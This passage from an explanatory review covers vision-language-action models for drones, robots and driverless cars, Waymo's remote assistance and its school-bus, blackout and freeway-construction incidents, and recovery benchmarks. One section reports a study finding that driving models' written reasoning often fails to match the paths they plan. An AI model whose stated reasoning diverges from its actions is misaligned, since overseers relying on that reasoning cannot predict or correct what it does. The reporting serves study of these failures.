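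Sinha and colleagues tested this in 500 simulated drone scenarios. Unlike the SteerVLA tests, these included the time needed for reasoning, with 1.5 seconds allowed for the answer. With their method, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. A controller that planned for fallbacks but ignored the delay reached it in 23% of cases, and one that planned only after detecting the danger reached it in 15%.

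However, a controller that can reach the chosen fallback can't make up for a wrong choice. In a separate test with written descriptions of flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. Newer models would probably do better.

The tests with cars covered only detection. On simulated scenes based on real failures, the best detector caught 95% of anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary scenes when given an error-free list of objects. At ten checks per second, that would average one false alarm every two seconds. Another detector worked directly from images, and its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% when its stored scenes came only from other routes. It flagged streets that looked new even when nothing about them was unusual.

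Cars also have fewer safe fallbacks than drones, which can often hover or land. Stopping on a highway can cause a crash, and there may be no shoulder to pull onto.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does the slow reasoning before an alarm goes off. During normal operation, a VLM occasionally looks for suitable places to go, such as empty flat roofs for a drone or vacant road shoulders for a car, and the system stores their positions. Another model lists general dangers, such as being close to people or high temperatures. When an alarm goes off, a fast embedding model compares the surroundings with these dangers, and a planner finds a path that avoids them. In one test, a walking robot treated a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as a hazard, though its stored data contained no accidents.

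On written descriptions of road scenes, the best version averaged 90% accuracy across safe and unsafe cases, compared with 86% for the best reasoning model that Ganai and colleagues tested. The choice of embedding model mattered a lot. The one that reached 90% on road scenes reached only 66% on data from the walking robot. Prepared fallbacks would also go out of date quickly in a car. At 100 km/h, a car is about 140 meters past an empty stretch of shoulder five seconds after passing it.

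### Alpamayo and reasoning in real time

NVIDIA has instead tried to make written reasoning fast enough to use all the time. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA that writes a short explanation and then plans about six seconds of driving. In road tests, it responded in 99 milliseconds, during which a car going 100 km/h travels less than three meters.

The explanations in its training data are short and follow a strict procedure. Annotators first watch only the two seconds before a decision and note what might influence it. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driving decision from a fixed list, and write an explanation that mentions only the causes they noted earlier and, where relevant, the route or traffic rules. This keeps them from explaining a decision by something that hadn't happened yet. The list has seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. One of the steering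 decisions is a recovery, in which the car abandons a lane change or similar maneuver and returns to the center of its lane. Humans wrote or checked roughly 10% of the explanations, and large models such as GPT-5 produced the rest.

Alpamayo-R1 has a separate action expert that predicts acceleration and curvature, which a simple model of how a car moves turns into a path. NVIDIA kept the expert's gradients from changing the VLM, as Driess and colleagues had done for robots. It then used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations, good paths and agreement between the two. Compared with a version that planned paths without reasoning, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, where the model's actions affect what happens next, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

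*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck in computing time, followed by generating the vehicle's movements. By August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the Alpamayo family included 1 Nano, 1.5 Nano and 2 Super.

Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and accepts images from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA describes it mainly as a tool for developers, who can use it to label recordings and train smaller models that run in the car. Its advantage over 1.5 Nano on NVIDIA's driving tests is modest. When each model proposed six paths for difficult scenes, the closest one was off by an average of 0.911 meters for 2 Super and 0.916 meters for 1.5 Nano. In closed-loop simulation, 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and 1.5 Nano scored 1.37 ± 0.10. On NVIDIA's test of reasoning about driving, 2 Super scored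 0.433, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502.

Unlike BIRDriver's VLM, Alpamayo works from camera images, so it can tell a fire truck from a van. BIRDriver's VLM gives its planner a few points, while *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo's action expert has access, at every layer, to the VLM's representations of the images, the car's recent movement, the prompt and the written reasoning. This loses much less information, but it also lets the expert plan a path from the images without using the reasoning.

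### Stated reasons and actual driving

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether the paths that models plan match their written reasoning. For example, a model might write that part of its lane is closed and that it will slow down and steer slightly left, but then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. They collected 1,000 unusual scenes over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather, and released them as KITScenes LongTail.

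A small classifier extracted four steering and acceleration actions from each model's reasoning and compared them with the path the model planned. All four matched in 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the ten models tested, but its paths fully matched its reasoning in only 14% of scenes.

That figure overstates the problem, because one mismatch among four actions counts as a failure. On average, 56% of Alpamayo 2's stated actions matched its path. If each action had an independent 56% chance of matching, all four would match about 10% of the time. Still, a person who used the written reasoning to predict the car's next move would often be wrong.

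To compare each model's reasoning with its path, Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of a car's movement to convert the stated actions into a second path. They scored both paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, with at most 4 for a reasonable path that ignored the instruction. For eight of the ten models, the stated actions scored higher on average and in 60% to 86% of the disagreements that weren't ties, so these models could often state a better action than the one they took.

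For the two Alpamayo models, the planned paths scored higher than the stated actions. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06 with its path and 4.69 with its stated actions. Wagner and colleagues conclude that its path planner correctly ignores a worse plan, but some of the difference may come from the conversion. Even an expert driver's actual maneuvers scored only 5.93 after the same conversion, so describing a path in four actions loses a lot of detail.

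The researchers also blocked the action expert's access to the written reasoning. Alpamayo 2's score barely changed, from 5.06 to 5.10, and Alpamayo 1.5's rose from 4.69 to 4.81. When the researchers made the models write nonsense, the paths got only moderately worse. The written reasoning thus had little influence on the driving in these scenes, even though NVIDIA had rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for making the two agree.

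This makes it harder to say why reasoning models drive better in unusual scenes. Alpamayo 2 scored well above the three driving models without reasoning, which scored between 2.74 and 3.52, but AutoVLA, another reasoning model, scored only 3.13. If removing the text makes no difference, Alpamayo 2's advantage may come from the VLM's general knowledge, from more driving data, or from learning to write explanations during training.

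These tests used recorded scenes, so other drivers couldn't react to the car, and the car's mistakes didn't affect what happened next. On simulated scenes, the scores correlated with closed-loop results at 0.59, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model would drive.

Wagner and colleagues suggest having a language model state the action and conventional control software carry it out, so that the car has to do what the model wrote. SteerVLA comes close to this because its high-level policy can influence the car only through the command it gives the low-level policy. But the low-level policy also receives the camera image and could learn to ignore the command, as Alpamayo's action expert seems to ignore the reasoning. A test could change the command, keep the image the same, and measure how often the car's path changes to match.

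## What driverless cars do on public roads when a scene is unfamiliar

Alphabet's Waymo already carries passengers in driverless cars, so its cars meet unfamiliar scenes in real traffic, which can't be paused like a simulator. A Waymo car can continue cautiously, stop in a safe place, or send a question to a remote worker. The worker gives advice, and the car keeps driving itself.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car may ask a remote worker which lane the cones close. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. They can then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or suggest a path. The car checks this advice against its own sensors and can reject it or delay acting on it. If the car has stopped and can't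 continue even with help, a crew comes to drive it away.

This resembles dividing a robot's control into a high-level and a low-level policy, with a person as the slower, high-level one. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey that month, Waymo wrote that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the cars resolve most questions before it arrives. An answer that takes seconds is much too slow for avoiding a collision, so the car has to do that alone.

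Waymo trained the vision-language component of its driving model from Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes, while a faster component handles immediate reactions. In Waymo's example, there may be room to drive past a burning vehicle, but the vision-language component can recognize the danger and prompt the car to take another route.

Other companies use remote workers too. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares Waymo with six of them, and none of the seven would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. May Mobility's workers can suggest or approve a driving choice but can't steer. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Zoox's remote help works much like Waymo's, while Baidu and WeRide in China use remote driving.

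In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman disputes that advising a car is so different from driving it, and argues that anyone who supplies one additional input is a driver. Whatever the legal answer, the objection matters for judging a car's common sense. If a remote worker decides which lane the cones close, the car's smooth passage through the site is evidence that the worker understood the scene and that the car can follow directions. Outsiders can't tell how much the cars work out for themselves without knowing how often workers make such decisions.

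### Dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A human driver would treat the first dark light as a four-way stop. After seeing a few dark shop windows and a second dark light, the driver would infer that the power was out and expect the next traffic light to be dark too.

Waymo's cars follow the same four-way-stop rule, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars had few problems for the first few hours, but that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing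 other drivers to swerve around them.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings probably involved no long wait.

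A small shortage of workers can cause long delays. Suppose 800 cars each drive for two minutes between dark signals and ask for confirmation at every one, and a worker takes 20 seconds to answer. With unlimited workers, the cars would send about 340 requests a minute, but 70 workers can answer only 210. Cars would queue until the average response took almost two minutes. If the cars asked at only every other signal, they would send about 185 requests a minute, and hardly any would have to queue. The penalty for asking was fixed in the household robot's choice between acting and asking, but here it rises steeply when many cars encounter the same problem at once.

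Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The cars already had the rule for a dark signal, but they needed to apply the explanation for one dark signal to the next, as a human driver would have. The fix is a sensible way to supply that inference.

Elon Musk wrote that the power cut hadn't affected Tesla's robotaxis, as Fortune also reported. This is weak evidence about Tesla's software, because the commission, in its questions to Waymo, gave Tesla as an example of a service with a driver in the car.

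### Stopped school buses

When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, a human driver should infer that children may be about to cross. The bus has stopped on purpose, so a car that waits isn't delaying it.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped on a side street next to a stopped school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, and its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), reports that the car passed near students who were getting off.

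Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains a series of similar errors. The company had programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. This software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

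The cars had detected the bus and begun to yield, so perception wasn't the main problem. They then followed a reasonable rule, getting out of another vehicle's way, in a situation where it made no sense. This is a semantic error, much like putting spoons in an oven. Waymo changed the software so that staying still for a school bus takes priority over that rule. It updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025 and announced a recall in December. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

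NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transportation safety board, describes another violation, in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers don't always wait for a school bus either.

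The car was already in a safe position and had asked the right question, but it accepted a wrong answer that its own cameras could have contradicted. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says the incident casts doubt on this. The office also asks whether the worker lacked a US license or saw delayed images. But the worker was in Michigan, where the typical transmission delay is about 0.15 seconds, so distance probably doesn't explain the wrong answer.

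Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles in the 2025–26 school year. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district said five of them came after Waymo had assured it that new software would solve the problem. In one case, a student was still in the road. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another violation on March 25.

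In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), so later changes may have helped, though schools were on summer vacation for part of that period.

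### Closed freeway lanes

Levine's minimum standard was that a driver who meets a fire truck and a lot of cones should slow down and not drive through the cones. Several Waymo cars failed to meet this standard in 2026. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. In a post that SFist (2026) reproduced, passenger Elliot Slade wrote that his car accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks while police followed.

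The gaps in a row of cones are wide enough for a car, but a human driver infers that the row marks a boundary and that there may be people on foot behind it. The empty road beyond the cones is a further sign that the road is closed, but a system that mainly looks for free space could rate it as the best route.

Waymo told the regulator that the cause was its software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognize the construction zone, or both (The Washington Times, 2026). A car might, for example, move away from merging traffic into a lane that workers had closed. As with the school buses, a rule that usually makes driving safer could override a more important one.

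Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles in June because it could let them drive into freeway construction zones, and the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) says the planned update would make cars detect these zones and avoid entering them. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

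Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three more Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on November 5, this time on Route 101. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic behind them. A human driver would see that the officers were driving slowly on purpose and assume they had a reason, such as debris or workers ahead. A system that represented them only as slow vehicles might try to overtake.

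California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It called their operation there an imminent hazard to public safety because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

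### When stopping makes things worse

A car that can't interpret a scene often reduces the danger by stopping, but it also becomes an obstacle. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing on the outage watched video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Emergency personnel had to move two of the cars. A police officer also had to drive a Waymo car out of the way at a shooting in Austin, according to *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026).

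Some of the driverless cars in San Francisco blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a center for law and technology, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car separately. A human driver would look at the surrounding cars and perhaps wave one through.

Stopping in a live freeway lane is more dangerous than stopping on a quiet residential street. If the lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, 50 drivers would approach the stationary car at speed during a two-minute stop, and each would have to react in time to the car or to the queue behind it. On the residential street, the same stop might inconvenience one or two people.

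Companies therefore try to get a vehicle out of the lane before it stops. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says in its letter to Markey that if a truck gets no answer from a remote worker, it would make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained worker move a car that is already stuck in the lane next to the shoulder. The car moves forward at 2 mph, or about 20 meters in 22 seconds, with its wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

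California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars must not enter, and must leave if they are already inside. A car inside a zone therefore can't just park, even in a good spot, because it would still be in the way.

But a rule to keep moving would be no better. A feature in Waymo's software meant to avoid blocking buses led cars to drive past children. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers another recall, describes cars on faster roads that slowed but didn't stop when they detected a potentially impassable flooded lane. Detecting that a scene is unusual isn't enough, because the right choice depends on why it is unusual. The car should wait for a school bus, take its turn at a dark traffic signal, make way for a fire truck, and stay out of deep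 water.

### A good crash record with strange mistakes

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall, but they could still have poor judgment in unfamiliar scenes, because such scenes make up too little of the driving to affect the overall result much.

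Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over 270 million miles, so 82% fewer would be 180. Suppose also that a truly unfamiliar scene occurs once per million miles and leads to an injury crash 1% of the time with a human driver and 10% of the time with a driverless car.

| Injury crashes in this example | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 997 | 153 |
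| 270 unfamiliar scenes | 3 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 |

The driverless cars could be ten times as dangerous in unfamiliar scenes and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Waymo attributes its safety partly to removing human errors such as distraction, fatigue and impairment. Paying attention all the time prevents many crashes on ordinary streets, but it doesn't help a car understand what a row of cones means.

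Crash statistics also leave out most of the incidents described here, since no one was hurt. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 school-bus citations in the weeks before and after would work out to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Violations look very rare per mile, but this figure doesn't show how often a car passes a stopped school bus when it meets one, which a parent would care about more.

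The lack of collisions is not very reassuring either. Even if one illegal pass in ten led to a collision, there would be a 28% chance of 12 passes without one. Reuters also notes that NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

Waymo's crash record also reflects the whole service, including remote workers, route restrictions and suspensions. That makes it the right measure for a passenger deciding whether to ride, but less useful for judging the software's general knowledge, because the car may have avoided crashes when a worker interpreted the scene or when it was kept off freeways. Less evidence is available for other operators. A California State Assembly paper counts 927 crashes that driverless-car companies reported to NHTSA in 12 months, but this industry-wide total can't be compared with Waymo's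 crash rate.

### Fixing one scenario at a time

After these problems, Waymo reordered two priorities for school buses, added blackout regions to the information its cars receive, and worked on detecting freeway construction. As an interim remedy for flooding, it tightened weather limits and updated maps, according to NHTSA (2026).

Restrictions like these can make the service safer immediately, but they don't improve a car's ability to interpret a scene. Keeping cars off the road in heavy rain doesn't teach them about floods. Software changes may do more, but a car that then handles the same scene correctly may have learned only about that scene. Improvement in related scenes that nobody had worked on would be better evidence of general knowledge. For example, a car that had learned why cones close a lane should also stay behind a line of flares or a row of patrol cars.

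The freeway incidents in November are evidence against that kind of generalization, since they came after restrictions and corrections for the same kind of scene. The school-bus violations are less clear evidence, because at least one after the update involved a worker's mistake and so doesn't show that the new priorities failed.

The recall reports suggest that the cars often had the relevant facts but weighed them wrongly. A programmer can rank two rules after a conflict between them has caused trouble, but a car that took each rule's purpose into account could also resolve conflicts nobody had foreseen. For example, cars should avoid blocking a bus so that it can continue its trip, but that reason doesn't apply when the bus has stopped to let children cross.

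Still, fixing one problem at a time can work well for a large fleet. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars were driving four million miles a week. At that rate, a scene that occurs once per million miles comes up about four times a week. Engineers can study it and update every car, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn from their own experience. A scene that is 100 times rarer comes up only about twice a year, so the cars have to handle it with the general knowledge they already have. Because they share software, several may then make the same mistake at once, as seven did on May 18.

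## How recovery is measured

Low crash rates and high success rates can hide poor judgment in rare scenes and poor recovery from mistakes. Suppose a careful robot makes a mistake in 10% of its runs and never recovers, while a clumsy one makes a mistake in 40% and recovers from three quarters of them. Both succeed 90% of the time. If each made a mistake in half its runs in an unfamiliar kitchen and recovered at the same rate as before, the careful robot would succeed 50% of the time and the clumsy one about 88%.

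Most benchmarks don't show which systems recover well from unexpected situations. Every LIBERO run starts with the objects in place and the arm ready, and the best models now complete nearly all runs. Bench2Drive scores whole routes, so it doesn't show how often a car recovered when something went wrong.

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted recoveries separately in 320 runs on a cheap real robot arm. π0.5 succeeded in 56% of its runs and recovered from 8 of 26 failures. Wall-X, another VLA, succeeded in 51% and recovered from 8 of 39. Two weaker policies succeeded in about a third of their runs but recovered from only 3 of 62 failures between them. The gap between the weaker and stronger policies is clear, but the one between π0.5 and Wall-X could easily be chance. Yu and Qiu also report "semantic" failures, which mostly means that a robot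 carried on as if it were holding an object it had failed to grasp. This is a failure to keep track of the scene, which a robot can avoid without knowing what objects are used for.

### Starting after the mistake

*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts each test after something has gone wrong. The researchers ran several policies, including π0.5 and OpenVLA, on 130 LIBERO tasks and let them fail without interference. They used a VLM to identify when the run in each video went wrong, then retrieved the simulator's record of the arm and objects from around that moment. A state counts as a failure if the current plan can no longer finish the task but some other series of actions could. The researchers also trained policies on human recoveries and ran them to collect more failures. The benchmark has 2,178 failure states.

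The VLM sorted the failures into four levels, and four experienced robot operators checked its labels. At level 1, the robot only has to retry, for example after missing an object that hasn't moved. At level 2, it has to adapt the action, for example when a coffee pot has fallen over and needs a different grip. At level 3, it has to restore an object before continuing, such as a bowl that a failed grasp has pushed out of position. At level 4, it has to restore the surroundings. In one case, a bowl that wasn't part of the task blocked the way to a wine bottle, so the robot had to move the bowl first.

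Each policy gets ten attempts from each state, five with the gripper open and five with it closed. The objects shift by up to 2 centimeters between attempts. An attempt succeeds if the policy completes the original task within 520 steps, or 26 seconds. The table gives simple averages over LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The last two models in the table are world action models, and the others are VLAs.

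| Successful recoveries | Retry | Adapt the action | Restore the object | Restore the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.4% | 26.4% | 14.2% | 5.1% |
| π0 | 46.8% | 23.9% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| π0-FAST | 40.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 3.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30.4% | 25.6% | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| Wan2-Policy | 17.8% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15.2% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 0.0% |

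OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO runs, but it recovers less than half the time even when it only has to try again. Ordinary scores also don't predict well which model will recover better. On LIBERO-100, the largest group of tasks, Wan2-Policy beat GR00T N1.5 by 14.4 points from a clean start but was 5 points behind it after a failure.

Some of the exact figures may be unreliable. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have identical scores in 7 of the 16 combinations of task group and level, including all four on LIBERO-100, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence. The decline from level 1 to level 4 appears in all six models, though, so it doesn't depend on those two. Liu and colleagues also score how consistent each model is across tasks. The two world action models score highest, but the researchers acknowledge that a model can also be consistent by failing nearly every time.

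None of the four levels tests a semantic error like the one in the oven example. The failure labels cover bad grasps, bad placements, displaced objects, collisions and obstructions, with a category for anything else. The closest example is a robot that picked up a bowl instead of the cream cheese, but the instruction named the cheese. The simulator checks success against a written condition, such as the bowl being on the plate, and "put away all the utensils" has no such condition until someone decides which places count. Levels 3 and 4 do test some of the physical work the oven example would require, such as clearing whatever blocks a drawer.

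Other recovery benchmarks have the same gap. FSR-Bench, described in *CARE* (2026), tests how two-armed robots correct deviations in their movements. In FAER, a model names a correction but does not carry it out.

### From recoveries to final success

A simple formula connects recovery with the ordinary success rate. If interventions never spoil a run that would have succeeded:

final success = first-try success + (1 − first-try success) × share of failures recovered

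Rearranged, it gives the share of failures recovered from two success rates:

share recovered = (final success − first-try success) / (1 − first-try success)

The formula changes how to interpret another result from *LIBERO-Recover*. When the researchers added 3,184 human recoveries to the training data, GR00T N1.5's average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its success on ordinary LIBERO tasks rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. *LIBERO-Recover* concludes that recovery training transfers poorly to mistakes made during ordinary runs.

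The formula predicts only a small gain. If GR00T N1.5 fails in 13.5% of runs after recovering from 17.8% of its mistakes, it must make a mistake in about 16.4% of runs. Recovering from 21.2% of those mistakes would raise its success to 87.1%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. OpenVLA-OFT's ordinary success fell slightly, from 97.1% to 96.6%, but it failed so rarely that any benefit from better recovery would have been hard to detect. These results are therefore compatible with full transfer, although the mistakes in ordinary runs may differ from those in the benchmark.

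*VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery by adding it to an unchanged policy, π0.5. A checker estimates whether the run is at risk and which stage it has reached, such as grasping or placing. If the risk stays high, the system discards the planned movements and adds a short recovery instruction for that stage to the original request. π0.5 carries this out and then returns to the original request. One version of the checker follows rules and uses the simulator's exact object positions, which a real robot wouldn't have. The other is a small learned network that uses camera images and the arm's position and recent actions.

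Success rose from 70.9% to 82.6% with the rule-based checker and to 80.2% with the learned one. By the formula, the robot recovered from about 40% of its failures with the rules (11.7 / 29.1) and 32% with the learned checker. The paper's summary presents these as results on standard LIBERO, but its detailed results show that they come from runs with three added disturbances: random noise in the movements, a 10-centimeter shift of the object, and a 10-centimeter shift of its target. A recovery rate is hard to interpret without a description of the failures. Without disturbances, success rose only from 93.7% to 94.2% with the rules and 94.1% with the learned checker, so the robot recovered from about 8% and 6% of its failures.

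Song and colleagues also report "recovery success" of 77% and 75% from their logs, about twice the shares that the formula gives. They don't explain how they counted, but the figures may include interventions in runs that would have succeeded anyway. Suppose that out of 100 runs, the rule-based checker intervened in all 29 that were going to fail and in 46 that weren't. If it rescued 12 of the 29 and spoiled none of the 46, then 58 of those 75 runs, or 77%, would succeed, even though the robot recovered in only 41% of the runs that were going to fail. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers need to run the plain policy from the same starting states and compare the results.

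On a real robot, success rose from 82.5% to 88.3% over 120 trials per method. That is seven more successes, which could be chance.

### How long the robot may try

The comparison also has to give both robots the same amount of time. Song and colleagues limit normal execution to 280 steps and allow up to 100 more for each recovery. If the recovery steps don't count toward the 280-step limit, the plain policy has less time to correct itself, and part of the improvement may come from the extra time.

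A widely used software package for running LIBERO sets its step limits just above the length of the longest demonstration. On LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks, that leaves as few as 15 spare steps, less than a second at 20 steps per second. A robot that drops something late in such a run has almost no chance to pick it up again, however good it is at recovering. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) therefore doubles the limits, to 1,040 steps on LIBERO-Long, for both the plain policy and its own method.

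Backtrack adds a small network that uses a VLA's internal features to predict whether the run will fail, much as SAFE does. If the predicted risk is high enough, the arm reverses its recent movements, often for about 50 steps, and the same policy tries again. The system records the arm's actual movements rather than the policy's commands, because it might otherwise try to reverse a movement that an obstacle had prevented. It needs no demonstrations of recovery and no VLM to choose where to restart, but it can't put displaced objects back. The steps spent reversing count toward the step limit.

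| LIBERO-Long, 2,500 runs per result | Plain policy | With Backtrack | Net share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

Doubling the time limit alone raised the plain policies' success rates by 2.3 to 3.7 points. For π0-FAST, the rate rose from 83.0% to 85.3%. Comparing plain π0-FAST at the usual limit with Backtrack at the doubled limit would have put Backtrack's gain at 9.4 points instead of 7.1. But testing both at the usual limit could have hidden most of the gain, because a single 50-step retreat takes more than three times the spare steps that some tasks allow.

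Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using some of the runs included in their results. On the runs they had kept separate, SmolVLA and π0-FAST improved about as much as before, but π0.5's gain fell from 1.6 points to 0.7.

The gains were also much smaller on LIBERO's shorter tasks, and three of the nine results there were slightly negative. Recovery attempts can spoil runs that were going well, which the simple formula leaves out. With that included:

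change in success = share of failures recovered × failure rate − share of successes spoiled × success rate

π0.5 succeeds in 99.2% of runs on one group of short tasks. Spoiling just 1% of those successes would cost more than recovering every failure could gain. The same trade-off makes the net figures in the table hard to interpret. For π0.5 on LIBERO-Long, a net reduction of 30% could mean that the robot recovered from 30% of failures and spoiled nothing, or that it recovered from 48% and spoiled 1% of its successes.

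The right time limit depends on the job, so researchers could report success at several limits. This requires no new runs if they record when each run succeeded. The time limit may also have affected the results in *LIBERO-Recover*, where no model recovered from any level-4 failure on LIBERO-100. Some of those tasks are long, and the robot had to clear an obstruction and then finish within 520 steps. The paper doesn't report how many of these attempts ran out of time.

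### Whether the failure was new

A robot that recovers during a test may be using general knowledge or a remembered example. Ai and colleagues couldn't determine which tasks were new to π0.7, even after searching its training data for air fryers. The Decoder compares this problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions appear in the training text.

*Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a system that automatically finds the training examples most similar to a test, using a VLA's internal features. A VLM then compares the test with each of these examples, using a list of possible differences from *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025). The VLM classifies the test as familiar, as looking different but needing the same movements, or as needing new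 movements.

With the best VLM for each task, RADAR classified 92.5% of cases correctly for picking and placing, 73% for unzipping a lunch bag and 64% for folding a dress, compared with about 33% for guessing. When a lunch-bag test needed new movements, the best VLM overall identified this only 54% of the time, so RADAR can make a test look more familiar than it is. The researchers also used RADAR on more than a million demonstrations. This showed, for example, that some tests an earlier study had classed as familiar had people in the background.

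RADAR compares only the first image and the instruction. This leaves out the failure, the most important part for recovery, because a kitchen with a jammed drawer looks like any other kitchen at the start. A better search would start from the moment of failure and look for recordings in which someone made a similar correction. A match would show that the correction wasn't new, though failing to find one wouldn't prove that it was.

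Removing data before training gives stronger evidence. *Learning Generalizable Robot Policy with Human Demonstration Video as a Prompt* (2025) tested skills such as pressing after removing every robot recording of that skill but keeping videos of people doing it. Ai and colleagues likewise trained π0.7 without the robot's own runs from their generalization tests. They also retrained the model without the 20% of robot data that had the most varied tasks, and it did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks than a version missing a random 20%. Only a developer with the full dataset can run such experiments, and retraining a large model for every test is expensive.

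A test of common sense should leave web data in the training data, because it checks whether a robot can use what it learned about ovens from text and pictures. The correction has to be new only in the robot's own experience.

### A test for the oven

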